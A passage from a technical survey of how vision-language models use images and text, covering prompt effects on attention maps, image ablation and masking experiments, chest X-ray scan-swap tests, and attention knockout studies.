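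When the question named the object, some heads that had paid little attention to the image under the general question, such as head 12 in layer 30, attended to the image more. The vaguer word "beings" had almost no such effect. Drawing the box on the image also changed little, and attention to the region inside it did not rise. However, Bi and colleagues mainly compared heatmaps by eye, and a head that attends more to the whole image may not attend more to the people in it. For the LLaVA-1.6 models, they reported only attention to the whole image because the tokens inside the box were hard to track.

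Asking for a caption also affects attention to the whole image. *CAI* (2025) compared one caption request with two other queries on each of 1,000 photographs. The caption request raised attention to the image in 65.92% of the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and in 30 of its 32 layers. In Song and Yoo's example, such a request also spread attention out. The amount of attention on an image can therefore change independently of its focus, so a study of grounding needs the bounding box.

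In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) used a "prompt ladder" to vary how fully the prompt described the image. Their computer-drawn images contained up to 50 simple shapes. The first prompt asked for the number of distinct objects, and later prompts added details. For images with a textured background, the second prompt named the colour of the objects, the third added their shape, and the fourth and fifth also described the background. They measured how much the most attended areas overlapped with the objects and, separately, with the background.

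In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL-A3B, the map moved towards what the added words described. Naming the objects' colour and shape increased the map's overlap with the objects and reduced its overlap with the background. When the prompt also described the background, one of two measures of overlap with the objects generally fell below its value for the first prompt.

Counting accuracy did not closely track the attention map's overlap with the objects. Naming the colour cut Qwen's average relative error on these images from 0.638 to 0.205, and the error was still only 0.238 with the fifth prompt, even though its background description drew attention away from the objects. When the objects themselves had a texture, more detailed prompts raised the overlap throughout, but Kimi's error grew from 0.076 with the first prompt to 0.174 with the fifth.

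These maps reflect more than attention, because both measures use gradients. One multiplies each attention weight by a gradient, which expresses how strongly the output responds to that weight, and the other is Grad-CAM. The maps can therefore overlap more with the objects because the answer has become more sensitive to them, even if the attention weights stay the same. The detailed prompts were also longer than the first one, and no control prompt matched their length with uninformative words. Sengupta and colleagues altered attention weights in a further experiment that used one fixed prompt. It tests whether attention affects counting, but not whether the shift between prompts changed the counts.

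### The same question in another form

In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the form of questions without changing the visual information needed to answer them. They rewrote about 10,000 questions from GQA, a collection about everyday photographs, and 300 from V*, a test of small details in high-resolution images, so that each had an open-ended, a yes/no and a multiple-choice version.

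They measured attention with rollout, which follows attention through the layers instead of averaging it. For each layer, rollout mixes the attention matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix, which represents the information that stays at its own position. Multiplying these matrices from the first layer to the last estimates how much each image token contributes to each output position, both directly and through other tokens.

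In Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GQA, the target box received 19% of attention for open-ended questions, about 12% for yes/no questions and about 13% for multiple choice. On V*, the relative drop was roughly half. Attention to sinks rose. The three question forms produced similar attention maps in the early layers and diverged from around layer 12. Since a yes/no question usually comes with an instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No", Fan and colleagues varied the question and the instruction separately. Changing the question's wording produced about three times as much variation in attention as changing the instruction.

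The rollout starts from the words the model produces, which differ between question forms. An open-ended answer might be "chair", while answers to the other forms are "yes" or a letter. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the kind of word the model is writing rather than how it processed the question.

Fan and colleagues then tested the link between attention and the answer. They computed how much attention had dropped in the yes/no run and scaled the weights back up by that ratio, because the two questions have different tokens and the open-ended attention map could not be copied across. One version raised attention to the whole image and kept its distribution, while the other moved attention into the annotated box and kept the total.

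| Intervention | V*, yes/no | V*, multiple choice | GQA, both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | +2.7 points | +1.6 points | about +0.2 points |
| More attention to the target box | +2.0 points | +2.9 points | about +1.3 points |

Attention to the right region therefore affects the answer, but these gains are modest evidence for Fan and colleagues' view that the attention shift is the main cause of the errors. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL and two other models got at least one of the other forms wrong for more than 15% of the questions they had answered correctly in open-ended form. A gain of 1.3 points looks small next to that rate, though the two are not on the same scale. The annotated box also gives the location of the relevant object, which might help with open-ended questions too. Applying the same boost to the open-ended runs would show how much of the gain comes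 from undoing the shift.

### A caption next to the image

Even accurate captions can make a model's answers worse. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) had models describe each image, then gave them this description along with the image and a question. They wrote two questions for each of 425 photographs. One was about the whole scene, such as whether people were skateboarding on a ramp. The other was about a small object away from the centre, such as a tower in the background, whose box covered less than 5% of the image. Both questions came with the same image and caption, so differences in image or caption can't explain a difference in results between the two questions.

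Li and Zhang measured attention from the answer position, mainly in the upper third of the layers. In InternVL2-8B, the caption reduced the image's share of all attention from 62.4% to 47.1% and received 22.3%. Within the image, the queried object's share of attention fell by 14.6 percentage points for detail questions and 3.8 for scene questions. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the corresponding drops were 16.9 and 4.5 points. The queried object also lost attention in the lower and middle layers, but less than in the upper layers.

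Any text that attracted as much attention as the caption would have produced a similar drop in the image's overall share. If the caption had taken weight from all other tokens in proportion, the image's share in InternVL2-8B would have fallen to 62.4 × (1 − 0.223) = 48.5%, close to the measured 47.1%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives 42.9%, against a measured 43.5%. But proportional dilution cannot reduce the object's share within the image, so the drop in that share shows a change in which parts of the image the answer position attends to.

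Li and Zhang replaced the caption with other texts of 56 tokens to test whether length explained the errors. The table gives accuracy for a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained to reason before it answers.

| Added text | Scene questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Neutral filler | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Caption of another image | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| The model's caption with its words shuffled | 63.0% | 66.0% |
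| The model's caption | 67.4% | 58.4% |

Length alone lowers accuracy on details by a point or two, while the intact caption lowers it by nearly ten. Li and Zhang ran these comparisons only for accuracy. They did not measure attention with the filler text, so length could still account for some of the shift in attention within the image.

For detail questions, accuracy across four models rose by 5.4 to 6.9 points when the caption mentioned the queried content and fell by 10.0 to 14.5 points when it did not. Most captions left out the small objects being queried, and InternVL2-8B's captions mentioned only 102 of the 425.

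Li and Zhang also intervened on attention at the answer position. They divided the weights on the caption by a chosen factor and rescaled all the weights to sum to one, which shifts attention back to the image. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on questions about details was 70.8% without a caption, 63.2% with one, and 72.5% when the caption's weights were divided by the best factor. Accuracy on scene questions stayed at about 70%, compared with 65.4% without a caption, so the caption's useful content still influenced the answer.

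The errors on details therefore depend on how much the answer position attends to the caption. But the intervention doesn't isolate the effect of attention shifting away from the queried object. Dividing the caption's weights doesn't change the ratios among the image tokens, so in the layer where the change is made, the object still gets the same low share of the attention on the image. Accuracy may have recovered because the model relied less on a caption that lacked the answer, or because it used more information from the image as a whole.

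### The question before or after the image

Reordering a prompt keeps every word, so prompt length cannot explain a change in the result. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that putting the question before the image lowered NaturalBench scores in four of five models, even though the image tokens can then attend to the question. A model scores on NaturalBench only if it gets all four combinations of two images and two questions right. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Three other models lost between 7.9 and 17.5 points with the question first, while the order made no significant difference to Gemma-3-27B.

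In Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer position attended more to the image when the question came first, even though that order gave worse answers. Attention to the image peaked across the layers at 0.237 with the question first and 0.094 with it last. Attention to the question peaked at 0.068 with the question first and 0.148 with it last. These measurements come from 150 cases that the model got right with the question last and wrong with the question first, so the sizes of the differences don't describe a typical question.

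More attention to the image also does not necessarily mean more attention to the right object. Abhinandan and colleagues tested one picture of a living room with two questions, "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?" When the image came first, the image tokens were identical for both questions, because the causal mask blocks them from using later text. When the question came first, the image tokens' vectors changed, but the change was spread over the whole picture and followed nearly the same pattern for both questions (correlation 0.98). However, when they translated the vectors into vocabulary words, the words did match the objects, and words about cats were concentrated on the cat. The test used only one image and measured the content of the image tokens, not the attention weights on them.

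To test whether the answer depended on the question or the image, they applied attention knockout to 250 yes/no cases chosen regardless of the outcome. With the question last, blocking the answer position's attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking its attention to the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking attention to the question had no significant effect, while blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking attention to random text of the same length as the question changed accuracy by less than a point in either order. The question-last result fits the route that Suharitdamrong and colleagues found, in which the question positions collect visual information and pass it on. But without blocking, the model was right in only 58% to 59% of these cases, not far above guessing, so the experiment could reveal only small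 effects.

Blocking the extra attention to the image made the answers worse, so that attention was not itself the problem. The model had more likely lost access to the question. Abhinandan and colleagues restored that access by repeating the question after the image, which raised the NaturalBench score to 35.0%. Adding up to 120 padding tokens after the question left the score at about 26.6%, so extra positions for computation did not help.

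### Earlier questions about the same image

Guo and colleagues put up to 16 numbered questions about a photograph into one prompt, after the image. They used 100 photographs and 1,597 questions. Because the image comes first, any change in an attention map has to come from the positions that attend to the image. They measured attention at the last token of each question, before the model produced any answers.

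In all 14 models, a question's target ratio was between 1% and 55% higher when it followed earlier questions than when it was asked alone. To separate this from the effect of a longer prompt, Guo and colleagues replaced the earlier questions with arithmetic and word puzzles of the same length. They also tried keeping the earlier questions but blocking them from attending to the image, while the current question could still attend to both their text and the image. The table shows five of the models, with the ratio for a question asked alone set to 1.

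| Model | Earlier questions about the image | Puzzles | Earlier questions blocked from the image | Change in accuracy from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.073 | 0.965 | 0.976 | −3.62 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.234 | 1.062 | 1.092 | −1.74 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.077 | 0.972 | 1.018 | −2.66 points |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.554 | 1.355 | 1.534 | −0.74 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.340 | 1.269 | 1.286 | −2.48 points |

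In nine of the 14 models, puzzles lowered the ratio and questions about the image raised it, so length cannot explain the rise. In the four Gemma-4 models, between 64% and 79% of the rise also appeared after puzzles unrelated to the image. These models had the largest increases, so without the puzzle control they would have looked like the best evidence that the content of the earlier questions had an effect.

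Blocking the earlier questions from the image lowered the target ratio and accuracy in every model. Accuracy fell by 1.77 points on average, and about a quarter of the answers that earlier questions had corrected became wrong again. When Guo and colleagues applied the block to a few layers at a time, the most sensitive layers were mostly early to middle ones. Attention to the target fell most in a group of layers starting 3 to 11 layers later. The models apparently store information about the scene in their representations of earlier questions, then use it to find the targets of later ones.

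This experiment shows that the two changes have a common cause, but not that one produced the other. The visual information in the earlier questions could improve a later answer directly as well as through the attention map. The sizes of the two effects also vary by model. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, lost part of its gain in the ratio but only 0.07 points of accuracy. Testing whether the attention map affects accuracy would require fixing the later question's map while the earlier questions still had access to the image.

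Asking questions together instead of alone increased the target ratio, and so attention to the target, in all 14 models, but accuracy across the models fell from 62.8% to 60.2%. Part of this drop happened later, when the answer positions could also attend to the other questions. Blocking that attention while keeping the shared reading of the image brought accuracy back up to 62.0%.

### Length, position and sinks

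The Gemma-4 results show that a map can shift towards an object for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the added words, and the object's position in the image may be one of them. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, found that visual attention is consistently biased towards the image border. A prompt that weakens this bias will raise the share of attention on any object near the centre, whatever the prompt is about. Random boxes of the same size don't fully control for this, because some lie near the border while the target may not.

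Sinks cause a similar problem. If a prompt reduces the weight on a sink outside the box, the box's share of the image attention rises even if the prompt doesn't direct attention to the object specifically. The ratio to random boxes can rise too, because some random boxes contain the sink and lose weight when it does. Researchers can leave sink tokens out of both sums if they identify the tokens in advance and exclude the same ones for both prompts.

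Comparing two named objects addresses more of these problems at once. Within one attention head, the ratio of the cup's weight to the plate's isn't changed by a sink or by extra text that only takes weight away. In the worked example, the logarithm of this ratio is 2 for the word "cup" and −2 for "plate". A general shift towards the centre could change the ratio, but it would do so for both nouns. If each object gains weight relative to the other when the question names it, neither object's position can explain the result. Both nouns should have the same number of tokens and the same position in the prompt.

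### The words tested so far

None of these studies ran exactly that experiment on a large set of images. Words that describe objects are covered best. Bi and colleagues compared a specific noun with a general one, and Sengupta and colleagues added words for colour, shape and texture. Fan and colleagues changed the grammatical form of a question, and the studies of captions and earlier questions added whole sentences, so their results cannot be attributed to one class of words.

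No one has run this kind of controlled comparison for verbs, prepositions, negation or number words. Guo and colleagues included questions about spatial relations, counts and order, but they changed the text around those questions rather than the relevant word in them. Researchers have compared nouns and verbs by blocking attention links, but they measured the effect on the model's answer, not on its attention map. An image of a plate between two cups would allow a clean test of prepositions. Changing "left" to "right" in "the cup to the left of the plate" keeps both nouns and should move attention from one cup to the other.

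## Changing or removing parts of the image and measuring the words produced

If a model answers "red" to the question about the cup, it should answer "green" when the cup in the picture is changed to green, and erasing the plate should make no difference. Experiments of this kind keep the words fixed, change the picture and record what the model then writes. They measure a total effect of the image, and most need no access to the model's internals. The difficulty is that nobody can remove a cup from a photograph without putting something in its place, whereas swapping "cup" for "plate" in the text leaves an ordinary question.

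### Ablation in both directions

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) used a method they called cross-modal input ablation to test both how images influence words and how words influence images. They tested two cross-attention models, LXMERT and ViLBERT, and three single-stream models, VisualBERT, VL-BERT and UNITER, all from 2019 and 2020. The five models started from the same language model and were trained on the same captioned images.

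The test pictures came from Flickr30k Entities, a collection in which annotators linked each phrase of a caption to the objects it names. In one test, the model had to predict a hidden phrase such as "girl" from the rest of the caption and an image that was complete, missing the girl, or missing all content. To remove a region, Frank and colleagues replaced its vector with the average vector of the dataset. In the reverse test, the model had to predict the kind of object in a hidden region, given the full caption, the caption without the matching phrase, or no words.

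Removing the whole image raised the loss (the prediction error) on hidden words by up to 25%. Removing the whole caption raised the loss on hidden image regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the matching phrase raised it by 0.5% to 3%. The two losses measure different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the words clearly had little influence on predictions about regions.

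The 25% overstates what the image contributes. A text-only model trained on the same captions predicted the hidden words better than the multimodal models did without an image. Part of their loss therefore probably came from the empty image, which was not part of their training. Removing only the girl also had a smaller effect than expected, partly because overlapping regions still showed some of her. When Frank and colleagues removed overlapping regions more strictly, the effect grew.

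To explain the asymmetry, Frank and colleagues looked at the training data. An automatic object detector supplied the correct label for each hidden region, but its first choice matched the annotators' noun in only 38% of the 10,159 cases where they could compare the two. If the caption mentions a girl and the detector's label is wrong, the caption doesn't help to predict the label, so a model may learn to ignore it. They also retrained models with a different loss, other starting weights, images before captions, and stricter hiding of overlapping regions, but the asymmetry did not change. They did not retrain a model on clean labels, so noisy labels remain their best guess at the cause.

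We can conclude little about decoder-only models from these results. Models like LLaVA do not learn to predict hidden image regions, and when the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the image tokens, regardless of label quality.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) measured how much the image and the text each contribute to the answers of four 7-billion-parameter decoder-only models. They used Shapley values, which average the change in an answer's probability when a token is added to different subsets of the other tokens. Unlike a drop in accuracy, this method also measures the image's influence when the answer is wrong. On a standard set of questions about photographs, text accounted for 85% to 97% of the total contribution. Its share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models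 explained their answers.

Without the word "cup", no image can determine the answer to the cup question, so the question's words get large Shapley values even in a model that uses the image perfectly. A text share of 90% therefore does not mean that the model hardly uses the image.

### Gender bias in an object detector

Removing all of the image also can't show which of its contents matter. Weng and colleagues concentrated on gender in the object detector GLIP. For each category of object, they measured how often GLIP reported one that was not there (its false positive rate, FPR), separately for pictures of men and of women. Their bias score adds up the differences:

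bias = Σ |FPR(object, men) − FPR(object, women)|

GLIP tended to wrongly report indoor objects in pictures of women and outdoor objects in pictures of men. On photographs from the MSCOCO collection, the score comparing pictures of men with pictures of women was 1.434. Comparing two random halves of the pictures of men gave only 0.278, and doing the same for women gave 0.359. Weng and colleagues then compared three interventions, one of which left both inputs unchanged.

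| Intervention | Bias on MSCOCO | Bias on PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Mask the people in the image | 0.967 (−32.57%) | 0.664 (−12.98%) |
| Replace "man" or "woman" in the text with "person" | 1.212 (−15.48%) | 0.720 (−5.64%) |

Weng and colleagues treat these reductions as the shares of the bias that come from the image and from the text. But the image edit changes far more than the text edit. Masking a person removes clothes, posture and anything the person is holding, while the text edit changes a word in a plain list of categories. The researchers acknowledge that such simple text probably lowers the text's share. Editing both inputs together also reduced the bias by less than the sum of the separate reductions, so the percentages can't be treated as parts of a total.

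Weng and colleagues measured indirect effects through the attention heads of each module to find where the effect passes through the model. The indirect effect through the image encoder was about 53% of the effect of masking people. Through the fusion module, where image and text features update each other, the image edit reduced bias on MSCOCO by up to 0.260, or 56% of the masking effect. The text edit, applied through the fusion module, reduced bias by up to 0.189. Weng and colleagues conclude that the image encoder contributes most, but by these figures the fusion module carries about as much of the image's effect. The two shares overlap because information from the image encoder passes into the fusion module.

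The practical test supports their emphasis on the image. They averaged each picture's features with those of a version with a face of the other gender. This reduced the bias on MSCOCO by 22.0% and lowered GLIP's average precision only from 46.6 to 46.2. Similar averaging for the text reduced the bias by 7.8%.

### Blank images and swapped scans

How much a model's accuracy drops without the image depends heavily on the questions. According to *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models that received noise instead of images still got about 95% of ordinary questions right, because the words made the correct answer likely. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions designed to prevent such guessing, and the accuracy of open models without the image fell to the level that text alone allows. The amount of the image removed also matters. In *Seeing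 without Looking* (2026), adding noise to an image often changed the answers little, while removing the image completely usually made performance drop sharply.

The problem is more serious in medicine, where a model could score well on chest X-rays by guessing from the name of the disease. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were multimodal models, two were text-only models that received just the question, and one was an image classifier that ignored the question's wording. One text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions where the disease or other finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes".

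The researchers first replaced every scan with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. Three of the multimodal models then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding. Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer questions about the cat photograph, with the explanation that "there is no chest". The image classifier, which could not decline, reported the disease in question in 84% of cases. Accuracy after such replacements mostly depends on a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

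Lotfinia and colleagues therefore relied mainly on swapping the scan for another patient's. One swap kept the correct answer the same, and the other reversed it. If a model uses the relevant content of the scan, its answer should change more often after the second swap. In the 452 cases where a radiologist had marked the location of the finding, they also blacked out either the marked region or a region of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that changed.

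| System | Swap, same correct answer | Swap, opposite correct answer | Marked region blacked out | Other region blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | too few cases | too few cases |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image classifier | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

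LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer reversed as when it did not, so they did not follow the content of the scan. The other three multimodal models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap made those answers wrong.

The image classifier has no words to rely on, yet it kept 40.5% of its answers after the same swap, so that half is not clear evidence that the model relied on the words of the question. A model may also keep its answer because it looked at the new scan and misread it. The masking results are ambiguous in the same way. Blacking out the marked region changed only 6.3% of the classifier's correct answers, even though the classifier depends entirely on the image, so it must have found enough evidence elsewhere.

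For comparison with the models, two radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. When the marked region was blacked out, one changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct and the other 13.3%. The three multimodal models that used the image changed 20.5% to 27.7% of theirs on the same cases. Lotfinia and colleagues had told the radiologists that if a mask hid what they needed, they should judge from the rest of the scan, and often they could. The marked regions were also imprecise. Two radiologists checked 120 of them and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main location of the finding.

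Both radiologists were more accurate than every system, scoring 86% and 82% against the systems' 50% to 73%. The first version of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, from June 2026, covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model was statistically level with a radiologist. The revised paper shows that such a result can easily arise when every scan contains the finding. On a separate set of 80 such scans, the better text-only model scored 83.8% and the majority vote of three radiologists scored 76.3%, but the difference was not significant. LLaVA-Med scored 100% on these scans by always answering "yes".

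### One phrase at a time

A model's radiology report may include statements that don't depend on the image. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, check each statement separately with a method called CLEAR. The method splits the report into short phrases, and a second model proposes the image region that each phrase is about. CLEAR blurs this region, has the original model write a new report from the same prompt, and checks whether the phrase is still there. If "small effusion on the left" still appears after blurring makes the left side unreadable, the phrase probably did not come from that part of the image.

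Besides checking whether the phrase remains after the blur, CLEAR measures changes in negation and in expressions of doubt, and how much worse the phrase fits the blurred image. A small model combines these measurements into a risk score. Zou and colleagues tested whether the score picks out hallucinations, meaning phrases that the image doesn't support. For reports by MedGemma on a large collection of chest X-rays, a hallucinated phrase received a higher score than a supported one in 79.75% of pairs. The best competing method reached 76.60%, and MedGemma's own average word probability reached 67.33%.

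Most of the labels in this test came from two language models that compared each phrase with a reference report. These labels show whether a phrase is correct, not whether the image caused the model to write it. In the chest X-ray audit, for example, LLaVA-Med's "yes" is often correct but never depends on the scan. On a stricter set of 200 phrases, half of them altered in one detail such as left or right, CLEAR scored 80.10% for reports and 82.11% for answers to questions. Clinicians had checked the labels in this set, but those labels also show only whether each phrase is correct.

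Phrases that denied a finding or called something normal made up 79.6% of the false alarms and 87.4% of the missed hallucinations. With "No pleural effusion", there is no effusion to blur, and the sentence is so common that a model may write it again whatever the image shows. When CLEAR can't find a region for a phrase, it blurs the whole image, so the test is no longer specific to that phrase.

The new report also differs from the old one in more than the phrase under test. It may omit an effusion because the blur hid it, or because an earlier sentence changed and affected what followed. Cao and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their poodle experiment by keeping the earlier words fixed. CLEAR measures the total effect, and Zou and colleagues note that their method does not establish formal causal attribution.

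### What each way of removing a feature leaves behind

All of these experiments require choosing something to replace the missing feature. The table shows the usual options for the red cup.

| Method | What may remain of the cup | What the edit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Its colour, position and rough shape | A soft patch in a sharp picture |
| Black or grey fill | Its position and size, and its outline if the fill follows it | A flat area with hard edges |
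| Inpainting (filling the gap with generated background) | Its shadow or reflection | Invented background, sometimes with visible errors |
| Swapping in another image | Nothing | Other objects, another layout and different light |
| Dropping the cup's image tokens | Traces in neighbouring tokens | A gap in the sequence of patches |

The right way to alter an image depends on the question. Blurring a red cup can hide the writing on it but leaves the cup red, so blurring is a poor test of whether a model sees the cup's colour. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) filled objects with uniform grey inside outlines drawn by a segmentation model. This removes colour and texture, but a cup-shaped grey area may still be recognisable as a cup.

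Masking part of an image can also add features that the model treats as evidence. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, an image classifier that slides filters over the picture. It labeled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which fits the black squares rather than the animal. The classifier's answers changed quickly even when the squares covered the least relevant parts. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its wrong answers had little to do with what was still visible.

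This bias also distorts explanations. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that finds important image regions by masking them one after another. When they repeated the test on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the regions LIME selected agreed barely more than random selections would. Training the classifier on masked images reduced the bias.

A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out entirely instead of painting over them. The model then mostly kept its original answer or gave one that suited the remaining picture. Researchers can do the same with multimodal models, but if they drop the cup's tokens after the image encoder has finished, neighbouring tokens may already contain information about the cup. Dropping the patches before they enter the encoder avoids this.

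Zou and colleagues found that the editing method mattered much less. They replaced the blur in CLEAR with a mask, the region's average colour or noise, and for MedGemma on the large X-ray collection the score stayed between 79.60% and 79.75%. For LLaVA-Med on a smaller collection it ranged from 75.67% to 78.40%. These scores measure how well CLEAR ranks many phrases, so individual answers may still have reacted differently to each edit. Lotfinia and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by masking a second region of the same size as a control. For Qwen3-VL, masking the control region changed 13.5% of the answers, compared with 17.5% for the marked region, so most of the apparent effect was not specific to the finding.

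Inpainting produces more natural pictures. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives the example of removing a woman's sunglasses from a photograph and testing the statement that she is wearing sunglasses. The model's probabilities for the possible answers shifted by 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is one of several examples with large shifts, so it illustrates a successful edit rather than the average effect.

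Even a good edit may leave clues outside the erased area. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from road scenes and had five people rate the results of three methods. It discarded scenes where the edit left evidence of the object, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail lights. A model that still brakes in such a scene may be responding to the glare. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers inpainting and blurring good candidates for erasing information but notes that there is no agreed best method and that the choice of inpainter or type of blur can affect the result.

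Swapping in another image avoids artificial pixels but changes more of the picture. Lotfinia and colleagues matched their replacement scans only on the finding in question, so the new patient could also have different devices or other diseases, and these might explain a changed answer. The X-rays could also have been taken from different directions, but the three multimodal models that used the image still did so when the direction was the same. Golovanevsky and colleagues use pairs of images that differ in a single element for patching, which comes closer to isolating one feature. Researchers can also swap the image inside the model. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) replaced stored image states while the model was answering and found that the answer shifted towards the new content.

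### Whether edited images help people predict a model

An intervention can reveal a causal effect without helping people understand the model. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested whether seeing interventions helped online workers predict the behavior of a transformer that answered questions about photographs. In the first experiment, people saw a photograph, a question and the model's answer. Some also saw two versions of the photograph with different regions inpainted, along with the model's new answers. Everyone then predicted whether removing a third region would change the answer. People who had seen the edits were right 66.98% of the time, compared with 61.30% for the others.

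In the second, harder experiment, people had to predict whether the model would answer the same question correctly for a different, unedited photograph. The overall score in the table is the average of the two columns before it, so that people could not do well by trusting the model every time.

| Examples shown beforehand | Right when the model was correct | Right when the model was wrong | Overall |
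|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Edits guided by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

Overall, the edits guided by human attention beat random examples by only 1.5 points, but they helped people spot errors. They were the only examples that brought people above 50% when the model was wrong. If an object that should decide the answer is removed and the answer stays the same, people have a reason to distrust the model. Real photographs with a different answer mostly made people more confident that the model would be right.

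Alipour and colleagues used the model's own attention to guide edits, removing one region with high attention and one with low attention. They took the attention weights from the last layer and averaged them over all heads and all question words. These edits did not help significantly, and their overall score was below that of random examples. Regions that people had marked as relevant made better examples than regions chosen from the attention map. Alipour and colleagues did not check how often removing each kind of region changed the answer, so the map may have missed the regions the model used, or it may have found them but produced edits that people could not interpret.

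## Cutting the attention links between words and image

Attention knockout removes one route from the image to the answer at a time and leaves the picture and the question intact. Editing the picture changes everything the model computes from it, so an edit can't show which route the information takes. Suppose a model answers "red" when asked the colour of a cup. We then stop the words of the question from attending to the image, but still let the position where the answer begins attend to it. If the model no longer answers "red", its answer depended on the links from the image to the question. If it still answers "red", the colour can reach the answer another way, though that may not be the route it normally takes.

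### How a knockout works

The technique comes from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues of how text-only models recall facts. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to questions about images. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and record the probability p₁ of its answer.
2. Choose the reading positions T (such as the words of the question), the source positions S (such as the image tokens), and the layers in which to block the links between them.
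3. In every head of those layers, set the score from each position in T to each position in S to minus infinity. For the mask, this means M′(t, s) = −∞ if t is in T and s is in S, and M′(t, s) = M(t, s) otherwise.
4. Apply softmax. The blocked links get a weight of zero, and the remaining weights of each reading position again add up to one.
5. Run the rest of the network, record the probability p₂ of the same answer, and compute the relative change, 100 × (p₂ − p₁)/p₁.

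Because of step 4, a knockout also strengthens the remaining links. If the blocked links carried a share w of a position's attention, every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − w). In the worked example with three image tokens, blocking the link from the word "cup" to the cup's image token multiplies the weights on the plate and the table by 4.7.

The relative change in step 5 can overstate the change in behaviour. A 60% drop takes the probability of "red" from 0.90 to 0.36, but "red" may still be the most likely answer. Some studies therefore report accuracy, or how often the answer changes.

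### Two stages in LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues applied knockout to four LLaVA models, in which the image comes before the question. They used six types of question from GQA, with about 920 questions per type. Three types offer two options, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" The others ask what two objects have in common, whether either of two kinds of object is present, or where in the image an object is. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe questions that are fairly easy for these models. They blocked links in nine neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the network.

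They first blocked attention from the last position, where the answer begins. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, blocking that position's attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for questions about an object's attributes. Blocking its attention to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight drop for questions about where an object is.

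If the last position takes so little directly from the image, the question's positions have to supply the visual information. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked the question from attending to the image and found two separate drops in the answer's probability. Blocking in the lowest layers, roughly 0 to 4, reduced it by about 60% on average over all six question types. Blocking near layer 10 reduced it by about 21% for four of the types and by less for the questions that compare two objects or ask whether either is present.

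Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those on the objects named in the question and all the others, to find out what information passes from the image to the question at each stage. Blocking the other tokens accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the tokens on the named objects accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question's positions first receive general information about the whole image and then details of the named objects.

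In most pictures, far more patches lie outside the named objects than on them, so the first drop may partly reflect the number of blocked links. The number of links can't explain the second drop, where the smaller group had the larger effect. Unusually large image vectors, which tend to carry information about the whole scene, don't explain the pattern either. The results stayed the same when Zhang and colleagues excluded the patches with such vectors, about 3 of the 576 per image.

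In all four models, the surroundings mattered in earlier layers than the named objects did, but the shape of the curve varied. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first drop was much smaller. The model built on Llama 3 showed a single drop, and the two stages became visible only when the researchers blocked the two groups of patches separately.

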